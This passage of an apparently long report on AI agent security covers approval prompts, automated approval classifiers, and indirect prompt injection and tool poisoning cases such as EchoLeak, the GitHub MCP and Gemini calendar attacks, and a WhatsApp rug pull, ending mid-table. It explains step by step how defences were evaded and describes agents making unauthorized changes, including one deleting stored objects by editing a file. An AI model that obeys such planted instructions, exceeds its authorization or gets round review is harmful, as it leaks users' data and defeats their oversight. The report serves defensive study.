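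In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user asks for a new entry for yesterday with the amount 23.50. The certificate contains that amount, so the gateway rejects a call with 2350. The invoice is harder because the user never mentions $4,200. That figure is in the builder's email, which isn't allowed to authorize anything. The gateway could leave the amount unlimited or ask the user to confirm it after the agent has read the email. Zhu and Wang recommend the second approach for requests such as finding duplicate records and deleting one, with one certificate for finding the records and another for the deletion after the user has chosen. This is safer, but it brings back an approval prompt.

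Tests of the gateway used three open-weight models and 34 invented tasks, each repeated three times per model. Of the 306 runs, 108 were ordinary requests and 198 involved an attack or an ambiguity. In those 198 runs, the gateway carried out no unsafe action but accepted 40 unsafe drafts. Of these, 24 came from attempts to increase an amount that the certificate failed to limit. In the other 16, a poisoned tool description disguised a deletion as the creation of a record.

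The gateway didn't complete any of the 108 ordinary requests outright. For 36 of them, it produced a draft for a person to review, and for 67, the model wrote a call that the system couldn't use. Of the other five, four ended with the gateway asking for clarification and one ended in an unknown action.

The absence of unsafe actions is weak evidence that intent certificates work. The underlying system already turned risky changes into drafts, and in a separate test with scripted calls it carried out no unsafe actions even without certificates. Zhu and Wang didn't run the real models without certificates, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't isolate the certificates' effect. They also wrote the tasks and the correct answers.

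In a separate test of 55 requests per model, the models correctly identified the kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. Zhu and Wang then applied stricter rules, which they had written after seeing the failures, to the recorded runs. Unsafe drafts fell from 40 to zero, but useful drafts also fell, from 36 to 15.

### Who interprets an ambiguous request

If the team has two Danas, "Tell Dana" is ambiguous to software, even though the user knows which one they mean. The agent can choose one, a separate checker can review the choice, or the host can ask the user.

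Wang and colleagues tested whether a checker helps. In their main design, the intent contract, a strong model plans but has no tools. For each step, it briefly states its goal and quotes the user's words. A smaller model compares this statement with the user's message and writes the tool call. The researchers compared this design with two kinds of reviewer that could only approve or refuse the strong model's commands, and with the strong model working alone. The 96 requests came from AmPermBench, a set of ambiguous system-administration tasks that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to each request explaining its unfamiliar terms.

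None of the checkers reduced the number of runs with an unauthorized change. The strong model alone made such a change in 14 of 96 runs, compared with 18 and 25 with the two reviewers and 29 with intent contracts. Agents with a checker also acted more often. Among runs that changed anything, between 40% and 49% had a wrong target in all four cases.

All these errors came from requests about a range, such as "stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". When the user named an exact job or a single ticket, no system changed the wrong object in 48 runs. The checker could read the user's words but not the list of jobs, so it couldn't tell which ones belonged to the user. An extra instruction to decline when unsure didn't help. Unauthorized changes occurred in 30 runs with it and 29 without it.

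Intent contracts helped when the agent added work that nobody had requested. The smaller model could carry out only the authorized part of a command, and it completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs. A reviewer limited to accepting or refusing the whole command completed 16 of 30. Most approval prompts have the same limitation. For example, the user can't remove one sentence from the message to Dana and approve the rest.

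A host can therefore let the agent resolve ambiguity when it is only reading, but have the user resolve it before the agent changes anything. Ordinary software can enforce part of this. If the search for "Dana" returns two people, the host can show each person's full name and team and hold the message until the user selects one. This doesn't help if the search returns only one Dana and she is the wrong one.

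### What an approval prompt shows and hides

Suppose the host asks before sending the message:

```text
Example Assistant wants to use send_message (Team Chat)

  recipient:  U7F2K9
  text:       The builder's invoice for $4,200 is due on 30 November.

  [Allow once]   [Always allow]   [Refuse]
```

The prompt shows the tool, the company and the exact text. The user can check the amount if they remember it or open the invoice. But they can't tell who `U7F2K9` is, so the host should look up the identifier in the chat company's directory and show the name listed there. The host shouldn't rely on the model for the name, because the model may have attached the wrong one to the identifier.

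The prompt omits other details. The user can't tell whether $4,200 came from the builder's email or the model invented it. They also can't see what else the agent has read, which matters if a harmless-looking message contains a code from a private file. The prompt describes the call the host will send, but the chat company's server could do something else with it. A long message may also continue below the visible part of the window.

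When an agent asks to send a message to Dana, "Allow once" covers only that message. "Always allow" usually covers the whole tool, so the agent can then message anyone without asking again. A safer option would let the agent message only Dana, and only for the rest of the conversation. The host should also list standing permissions where the user can find and remove them, since few people will remember months later what they allowed.

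A standing permission may also remain in force after the tool that the user approved has changed. MCP doesn't require a new prompt when a tool's definition changes. A host can save a fingerprint of the definition at approval and ask again if the current definition doesn't match it, although this won't detect a change in the server's code alone.

Hosts can reduce prompts by asking only about tools that change something, but they can't rely on a server's read-only label for a tool, because MCP doesn't verify it. Zhu and Wang's guarantees likewise depend on each tool's real effects staying within its declared ones, and their analysis excludes dishonest tools.

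Even an honest read-only tool can leak data. To search a supplier database, the agent sends a query to the company that runs it, and that query might contain the whole invoice. A token without write access is a better safeguard against changes than trusting that a tool is read-only, as long as an independent service enforces the restriction. If the same company runs the tool and holds the data, the user has to trust that company.

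### How carefully people read prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if only one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%. By comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do read when they have something substantial to decide.

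Anthropic also commissioned a direct test, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which repeated requests make people stop paying attention.

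The 13.6% may be too low for people working on their own projects, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was watching how they handled prompts. Each saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

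Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, and in practice such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A host that prompts too often can therefore end up with less oversight than one that prompts occasionally.

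### Automated approval

In Claude Code's auto mode, another model takes over most approvals. Anthropic describes two defences. One scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads the results. The other, a classifier, reviews proposed actions before they run.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile text. So if the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't tell whether the identifier came from a real search or the agent made it up.

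A quick first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage reasons about the same material more carefully. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also increased the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The two stages together missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out.

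With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Ji and colleagues tested the same weakness deliberately. They ran 128 ambiguous requests through auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agent attempted 253 changes. Of the 142 unsafe ones, auto mode allowed 115, or 81%. Many of these never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without review. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored objects, it sometimes edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect.

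Of the changes that reached the classifier, auto mode allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues warn that these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their benchmark places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Another Claude model judged every action, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of the 50 sampled. The test also predates changes Anthropic made by August 2026. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the system, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, and its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

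In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers caught six that it allowed. Having a similarly careless human review the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the total only to 943. These commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many of those in AmPermBench were wrong only because of whose jobs or files they affected.

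Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the type of work.

Automated approval also depends on where an instruction appears. When *Ajar* (2026) placed instructions for test calls in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. Allowing these calls follows the user's requests, but gives little protection to someone who pastes in a stranger's instructions without reading them. But Anthropic's August 2026 article describes a category of actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request.

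Wu and colleagues instead try to predict what each user would decide. They asked 205 people which data an imagined assistant could share in various situations, then trained a system on the answers. It predicted decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 66.9% for users with no earlier decisions to learn from. Some of the participants' choices gave tools too much or too little access, and a system that copies people's decisions will copy these mistakes.

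### Current consent rules

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before running commands or changing files. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, reports that Claude Code also asks in this mode before reading files outside the folder where it started.

Auto mode sorts actions into three groups. Built-in tools that only read or search run without review, as do edits to files inside the project. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and tools from outside companies. The user can write a rule that always allows a particular tool, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to run any code. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present.

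Anthropic controls the code of the first-party tools that skip review, so it doesn't have to rely on someone else's read-only label. In this system, the accounts company's `create_bill` and a search on the same server would both go to the classifier. A default rule blocks sending data to a service the user never specified. The invoice request names the accounts program, which should make the classifier more likely to allow the call.

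Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that since version 2.1.283 it has been the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. A project's own settings file can't turn it on, so a downloaded project can't set its own level of supervision. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, so the change now affects people who don't write software. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

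OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar choice between an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. Wu and colleagues say ChatGPT's permission methods are adapted from earlier systems such as phones, where users grant access when they install an app or when the app first needs it. They argue that neither moment suits an agent, because nobody knows at installation which data a future request will need, and during the work an agent may need so many pieces of data that the permission prompts defeat the purpose of using it.

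### What gets through

An agent that asks a user to approve 30 actions a day makes 7,500 requests over a year of 250 working days. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the user reviews 7.5 harmful actions a year on average. A user who catches half of them approves the other 3.75.

Now suppose a filter removes nine prompts out of ten. If *H* is the number of harmful actions, *f* is the share that the filter wrongly approves, and *c* is the share of the remainder that the user catches, then the number that get through is:

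> *H* × [1 − *c* × (1 − *f*)]

| Arrangement | Prompts a year | Harmful actions the filter approves | Share the user catches | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 7,500 | 0 | 50% | 3.75 |
| Filter removes only harmless prompts, and the user pays no more attention | 750 | 0 | 50% | 3.75 |
| Same filter, and the user pays more attention | 750 | 0 | 80% | 1.5 |
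| Filter also approves 20% of harmful actions | 750 | 1.5 | 80% | 2.7 |
| Filter also approves 50% of harmful actions | 750 | 3.75 | 80% | 4.5 |

Fewer prompts improve safety only if the user reads the remaining ones more carefully. If the user catches 80% of the harmful actions they are asked about, they are better off than before as long as the filter approves less than 37.5% of harmful actions without asking. If the host instead removed nine in ten prompts at random, 6.9 harmful actions would get through.

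The measured figures give very different results. If users caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's test, 6.5 of the 7.5 would get through manual review. Auto mode, which caught 89% in the same test, would let through 0.8. If the harmful actions resembled those in Ji and colleagues' study, auto mode would let through 6.1, nearly as many as the inattentive user. Automated review is therefore clearly better than manual review at stopping obviously dangerous commands, but it is much less dependable when an action looks normal and has the wrong target.

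Automated review can also block harmless actions. If it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, a user with 7,500 harmless actions a year would have about 30 blocked, and the agent could often find another way to proceed. Much higher rates could weaken security, because, as *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points out, repeated wrongful refusals may lead users to turn off the guardrail or grant broader permissions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which gives users a strong reason to accept the remaining risk.

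An allow list is simpler and more predictable than a classifier. The user can let the agent create calendar events without asking, and ordinary software will apply that rule the same way every time. But a list that names only tools can't distinguish a $4,200 bill from a $42,000 one. Adding a supplier and a maximum amount fixes this, but someone has to write and update the rules.

Every harmful action counts equally in the table, but prompts based on risk can also account for how serious a mistake would be. The user can delete a mistaken calendar event in seconds but may never recover a payment. For the invoice, the host could create the event without asking, create the bill as a draft, and show one prompt with the builder's name, the $4,200 amount and Dana's full name before it finalizes the bill and sends the message.

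## Hostile instructions in the data that tools return

Security researchers call a prompt injection indirect when it reaches the model in text that a legitimate tool returns, such as an email or a calendar invitation, rather than from the user.

### An altered invoice

Suppose a thief breaks into the builder's mailbox and adds a paragraph to the invoice email before it goes out. The thief writes it for AI assistants, and presents sending copies of recent invoices to an outside address as a normal part of processing the bill. The user then makes the usual request:

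1. The agent opens the email, and the model reads the thief's paragraph along with the amount and the due date.
2. The model takes the paragraph as part of its task and requests a search for other invoices. The host allows the search because the user lets the agent read mail.
3. The model requests a new email to the thief's address, with the invoices attached. If the user has allowed sending without a prompt, the host makes the call.
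4. The agent saves the file, creates the bill and the event, messages Dana, and reports that everything is done.

Current models ignore most such paragraphs, so most attempts fail at the second step. When one succeeds, the agent becomes the thief's confused deputy. The mail service accepts the email because the token allows sending and the service never receives the user's request. If the thief had asked for a second bill instead, the accounts company would have been in the same position.

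In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of research on agent security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the underlying fault "instruction boundary collapse", meaning that the model fails to separate commands from content. The thief could also change the bank details on the invoice without planting any commands. This is ordinary invoice fraud, which works on people too. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still copy the false details, because the user asked it to use the details on the invoice.

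### Three conditions for stealing data

An attacker can steal data through an agent when three conditions hold at once:

- The agent can read private data.
- The agent reads text that an attacker may have written.
- The agent has some way to send data out.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Tools that are harmless separately can supply all three conditions together:

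| Tool | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the user's own files | Yes | No | No |
| Open web pages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Post in the team chat | No | No | Yes |

An agent that can both read a user's files and open web pages can leak private data, even though both tools only read. A hostile page can lead the agent to read a file and then request a web address that contains the file's contents. The attacker's website records every address requested, so the attacker gets the data. Neither tool alone creates this risk, because an agent that only reads the user's own files never sees an attacker's text, and one that only opens web pages may read hostile text but has no private data to leak.

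A user may connect these tools months apart. Each consent page describes one service, so the user never sees a warning about the combination. A single server can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, lets an agent read private code, read comments from strangers and publish changes.

Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft, but it doesn't prevent other damage. An attacker who wants to delete the user's meetings or enter a false bill needs only an agent that reads untrusted text and has a tool that can make the change.

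### Counting the ways out

A thief needs a route from one of the user's services to an outsider. Suppose the agent in the invoice example can read all five services and send data out through four of them. Mail can send messages, the file service can share links, the calendar can invite guests, and the chat has channels that include people from other companies. The accounts program can only write to the user's own books. Data from any of the five services could leave through any of the four outlets, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of source and outlet. The total is the same as the number of routes between the services, but these pairs include a service paired with itself, as when the agent attaches old mail to a new message.

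A sixth service that can both hold private data and send it out raises the total to 6 × 5 = 30 pairs. In four of the ten new pairs, the new service's data leaves through an old outlet. In five, an old service's data leaves through the new service, and in one, the new service sends out its own data. If the user connects the sixth service without the ability to send data out, the total rises only to 24.

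The count measures an attacker's opportunities, not the probability of a theft. For a theft to happen, hostile text has to reach the model, the model has to follow it, the host has to allow the calls, and the source has to contain something worth stealing. Going from 20 pairs to 30 gives the attacker 50% more choices but doesn't make a theft 50% more likely, because one pair is enough if the model follows the text and extra pairs don't help if it ignores the text. The pairs also differ greatly in value, since a mailbox usually contains more secrets than a calendar, and an email can reach anyone while a chat message may reach only colleagues.

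A new service that strangers can write to can raise the probability more directly, because it gives them another way to reach the model. The count can also be too low, because data sometimes leaves through a part of the host that people don't think of as a tool.

### Three attacks on real products

Researchers demonstrated such attacks on three widely used products in 2025. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test attack on GitHub's official server, which programmers use to give agents access to their code. Aim Labs, a security company's research team, found the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an attack on Google's Gemini assistant.

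| | GitHub server | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Google Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A comment that anyone could post on a public project | An email from any sender | A calendar invitation or an email |
| Data reached | Private projects, with the user's salary and plans to move abroad | Anything in Copilot's context, including files, mail and chats | The titles of six meetings, and the subject of an email |
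| Outlet | A proposed change to the public project | An image address that the browser loaded automatically | A web address that the phone's browser opened |
| What the user did | Asked the agent to look at open comments, after choosing "Always Allow" | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Asked about events or emails, then said thanks |
| Evidence of real attacks | None reported | None, according to Microsoft | None reported |
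| Fix | GitHub can't fix it alone | Microsoft changed its own servers in May 2025 | Google added confirmations, link checks and detection |

### GitHub: a public comment and private code

GitHub stores code in repositories, which may be public or private. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, then posted an issue containing hostile instructions on the public one. When a user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the model read the instructions, opened the private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read.

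The agent used GitHub's tools as GitHub intended, and the only hostile element in the test was a stranger's comment. The test involved none of the "malicious or compromised tools" that the NSA describes as misusing broad access to a user's repositories. The broad token still mattered, because the agent would have had nothing private to publish if its token had covered only the public repository.

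Claude Desktop, the host in the test, by default asks the user to confirm each call. A careful user could have noticed a salary in the text of the proposed change. The demonstration assumed a user who had chosen "Always Allow", which Invariant Labs says many people do.

GitHub couldn't fix this by changing its server, because users want both to read issues and to propose changes. Invariant Labs proposed a rule, enforced by software it sells, that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have stopped this attack, but it would also stop an agent from copying a function from one project to another when a programmer asks, and it wouldn't cover private data from another service, such as mail.

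### EchoLeak: an outlet that wasn't a tool

Before answering a question, Copilot retrieves relevant material from the user's mail, files and chats. In the EchoLeak attack, an outsider sent an employee a long email covering many common office subjects, so that Copilot was likely to retrieve it for an ordinary question. The email also contained instructions for Copilot to take the most sensitive information from its context and put it into a web address.

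Microsoft had several defences, and Aim Labs got past each one:

- A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection. Aim Labs worded the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier didn't flag them.
- Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links in a less common format.
- The browser loaded images only from approved addresses. One approved Microsoft service would fetch a page from any other address on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker.
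- Copilot normally names the sources of an answer. The email included a request not to mention it, and Copilot complied.

The image made the attack "zero-click" because a browser loads the images in an answer automatically, so the data left as soon as Copilot's answer appeared. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own. A list of its sending tools would therefore have shown no way for data to leave, and an approval prompt before each tool call would never have appeared.

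The user still had to use Copilot at some point, but didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no setting or habit could have protected a company. He calls the fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside an organization leads the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent. He compares the email to a program with few permissions that uses a program with more permissions to open protected files.

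Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone "weaponized" prompt injection to take data from a production system. Their timeline, however, lists no attack outside the researchers' tests. Aim Labs reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and both made it public in June. Willison says he had already seen simpler versions of the technique in a dozen products. Those versions required the user to click a link, and EchoLeak's main advance was to work without a click.

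### Gemini: an invitation that waits for a reply

Nassi and colleagues hid instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. When a user asked Gemini about the week's events, the calendar tool returned the titles and the model read the instructions in them.

Google had tried to stop one service in Gemini from triggering another. Each service had its own agent, which only a main model, the orchestrator, could start. But the orchestrator had to read the calendar agent's output to answer the user. The researchers wrote instructions that took effect one turn later, when the user said something like "thanks". The orchestrator then started another agent itself, which Google's design allowed.

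In one test, one invitation led Gemini to build a web address out of the user's meeting titles, and a second led it to open that address after the user thanked it. In other tests, Gemini deleted a meeting, switched on a boiler, opened the windows of a flat, and started a Zoom call that showed the user on video. Blocking every route for data to leave wouldn't have prevented the attack on the windows, which stole no data. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android phones.

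The paper lists 14 attacks, one of them from someone else's earlier demonstration. The researchers rated ten as high risk or worse, because an attacker needed only a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day to prepare. An invitation also has to get into the victim's calendar. Google lets users automatically accept invitations from everyone or only from known senders, and the stricter setting wouldn't block an invitation from a colleague or a former partner.

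The researchers attacked only their own accounts and reported the problems to Google in February 2025. In its statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products. Google also says that it gave the work high priority and protected all users before the paper came out. Its fixes included more requests for confirmation, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers meant to detect planted instructions. Nassi and colleagues estimate that a set of defences they propose would make all the attacks "unlikely", but they base this on their judgement of how hard an attack would become, without a new test.

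### First-party tools and strangers' text

Microsoft ran Copilot and every other service involved in the EchoLeak attack, and Google ran the assistant, calendar and mail service involved in the Gemini attack. A user who refused all third-party connections would still have been exposed to both. Using only first-party tools protects people from a dishonest tool operator, but neither attack involved one.

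First-party tools can make an attack worse because they give the assistant access to more data by default. Copilot could retrieve mail, files, shared sites and chat history without the employee connecting anything, whereas in the GitHub case the user had decided to connect the server.

The maker of a first-party assistant can more easily fix a problem once someone finds it. Microsoft could change the classifier, the link filter and the approved addresses itself, and customers didn't have to do anything. No single company could do the same for the GitHub attack, which Invariant Labs says can affect any agent that uses the server. Even so, Microsoft needed about four months, and Google asked the researchers for 90 days.

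All three cases are demonstrations by people looking for weaknesses, so they show what an attacker could do but not how often such attacks happen.

### How often current models obey

Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions since those attacks. Developers now publish their test results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic compares its models with others on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Opus 5 followed planted instructions in 0.2% of single attempts. With up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

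The benchmark has 28 scenarios for coding, tool use and screen control, and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed. The attacks appear to be a fixed set that works against many models, so the attacker doesn't study the model's replies and try something better. An attacker who does adapt can be much more successful, as these results for single attempts suggest:

| Model and test | Attacker | Product safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
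|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed set of attacks | Apparently off | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed set of attacks | Apparently off | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Software that adapts | Off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Software that adapts | On | 2.09% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | Another AI model | Apparently off | 0.21% |

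The adaptive attacker, a Gray Swan tool called Shade, succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 14 times as often as the fixed attacks did. The tasks also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. VentureBeat, the source of the coding figures, also reports that safeguards in the product blocked about 70% of the attacks that got past the model.

How well safeguards protect an agent depends heavily on their quality. Anthropic tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Of all the attacks, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% against the model with its original safeguards, and 1.4% against the model with improved safeguards.

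OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI used GPT-Red, an AI model that invents attacks, both to train Astra and to run this test, so Astra may do better here than against an attacker with a different style. OpenAI dropped its older test of connected services because recent models nearly always passed it.

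Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.32% and 2.94% against its sister models Terra and Luna. Sol did worst in those tests, but the Opus 5 card describes Sol's sister models as less robust. A company choosing a model for its agents shouldn't rely on a single benchmark.

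None of these results is fully independent. Anthropic, Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States all helped to develop the benchmark on which Anthropic's model came first. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the same two institutes. Working together makes it harder for one company to choose an easy test, but all the developers have an interest in the results.

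The most encouraging result is in web browsing, where no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But if those scenarios were a random sample of all browser tasks, attacks could succeed in up to about 2.3% of tasks (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the same article.

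### When the attacker tries again

An attacker can send a second email as easily as the first. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each hostile email has a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker who gets one user's agent to read 200 of them has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰). With 500 emails, the chance is 63%.

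Repeated attacks, like an agent's own errors, aren't independent, so measured cumulative success rates tend to grow more slowly than the formula predicts. For Opus 5, the formula gives 3.0% after 15 attempts, but the benchmark measured 2.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan measured 4.7% for Opus 4.5 after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula gives 38% after ten and 99% after 100. A rate of 63% is still very high for a model that resisted more than 95% of single attacks.

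The agent's working environment also affects how fast the risk grows. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attacks. Product safeguards reduced the 200-attack rate only to 57.1%.

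An attacker who doesn't care which user they reach can send one email to many people. If 10,000 agents read it and the attack works 0.2% of the time, 20 users lose data on average. The attacker can raise this average by testing several versions on their own copy of the assistant and sending only the one that works best.

These percentages are shares of attacks, so they don't give the chance that an ordinary user loses data. Most emails contain no planted instructions, and a model that follows such instructions may still lack the tool or permission to do harm. Calculating the yearly risk would require knowing how many hostile messages reach agents, which none of these tests measures.

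## Tools that are themselves hostile, altered or exposed

An attacker who controls a tool can put instructions in its definition, which usually reaches the model at the start, even if the agent never calls the tool. The attacker therefore doesn't have to wait for the agent to open a hostile email. The attacker might have published the tool, altered one the user already trusted, or found a legitimate one that accepts calls from anyone.

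### Instructions in a tool definition

An attacker can offer a receipt scanner whose description is accurate but also contains an instruction for the model, such as to read a private file before every scan. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for this attack. Some hosts show users the description when they add the server, but few users will read it if it is several paragraphs long.

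An attacker can also hide instructions in the input schema, because each argument can have its own description. Willison discusses a tool that adds two numbers but has a third argument, which the model is supposed to fill with the contents of a private file. The tool returns the correct sum and sends the file to the attacker. Checking the call against the schema doesn't catch this, because the attacker wrote the schema to include the extra argument.

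A poisoned definition can also stay inactive until a chosen moment. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that makes the model forward the whole conversation when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could instead use text in the format of an access key or an account number as the trigger, to collect only the valuable conversations. Someone who tested the tool with a few ordinary requests would see nothing wrong.

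### Two tools with the same name

If the user's file server and the receipt scanner both offer a tool called `read_file`, the model can choose the right one and the call can still go to the attacker's. The outcome depends on whether the client keeps the first definition, keeps the last one, or stops with an error. The NSA warns that MCP clients often cannot specify exactly which tool to call. Some programs look up tool names in public registries as well as in their own code, so an attacker can publish a tool under a matching name and get the program to load it.

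A host can prevent exact name clashes by adding prefixes to tool names. It can also refuse duplicates, but then a hostile server that registers first could disable an honest tool by copying its name. Neither measure prevents near matches, such as `read_files` for `read_file`.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

A server's operator can also get approval for a harmless definition and change it later, which security researchers call a rug pull. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a rug pull with an instruction about somebody else's tool. The test agent, in the code editor Cursor, was connected to an honest server for the user's WhatsApp messages and to the researchers' own server, which offered a "fact of the day". It worked as follows:

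1. At installation, the second server described its tool as returning a random fact, and the user approved it.
2. The next time the server started, it supplied a new description. This contained false rules for sending WhatsApp messages, which replaced the recipient with the attacker's number and added the user's earlier messages to the text. The client didn't ask for approval again.
3. When the user asked the agent to send a message, the model followed the false rules and called the honest WhatsApp tool with the altered recipient and text.
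4. WhatsApp delivered the user's message history to the attacker.

The agent never called the fact tool. The hostile server never contacted the WhatsApp server, so isolating the hostile server's code from the rest of the computer wouldn't have helped. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help, because the agent had legitimate access to the readable messages. The attack could take only what the agent had already loaded into the conversation, such as a list of recent chats.

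Invariant Labs reports that Cursor asked the user before sending the message, although according to the NSA's summary the data left without the user's notice or approval. The confirmation prompt showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a one-word greeting. The stolen messages were far to the right, in a box with no visible scrollbar.

Invariant Labs also got the agent to leak the user's contacts using only an incoming WhatsApp message, but this was harder, and the researchers had to reword the message. They suggest that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description. If so, an attacker who writes a tool's description has an advantage over one who can only send the user a message.

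### How often poisoned tools succeed

The broadest measurement comes from *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), by Shaikh and Montaruli, two researchers at the software-monitoring company Dynatrace. They tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios in 12 software setups, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Eleven of the setups were agent frameworks, which are kits that developers use to connect a model to tools, and the twelfth was OpenAI's interface with no framework.

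In each test, the agent had an honest server with tools for handling files and making web requests, a hostile server with a poisoned tool, and a folder containing a planted secret. It then received a harmless request. The researchers recorded every tool call and ran a web server that acted as the attacker's, to see what data reached it. Errors and unsupported models eliminated 505 combinations, leaving 9,215 with a result.

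| Result | Combinations | Share of the 9,215 |
|---|---|---|
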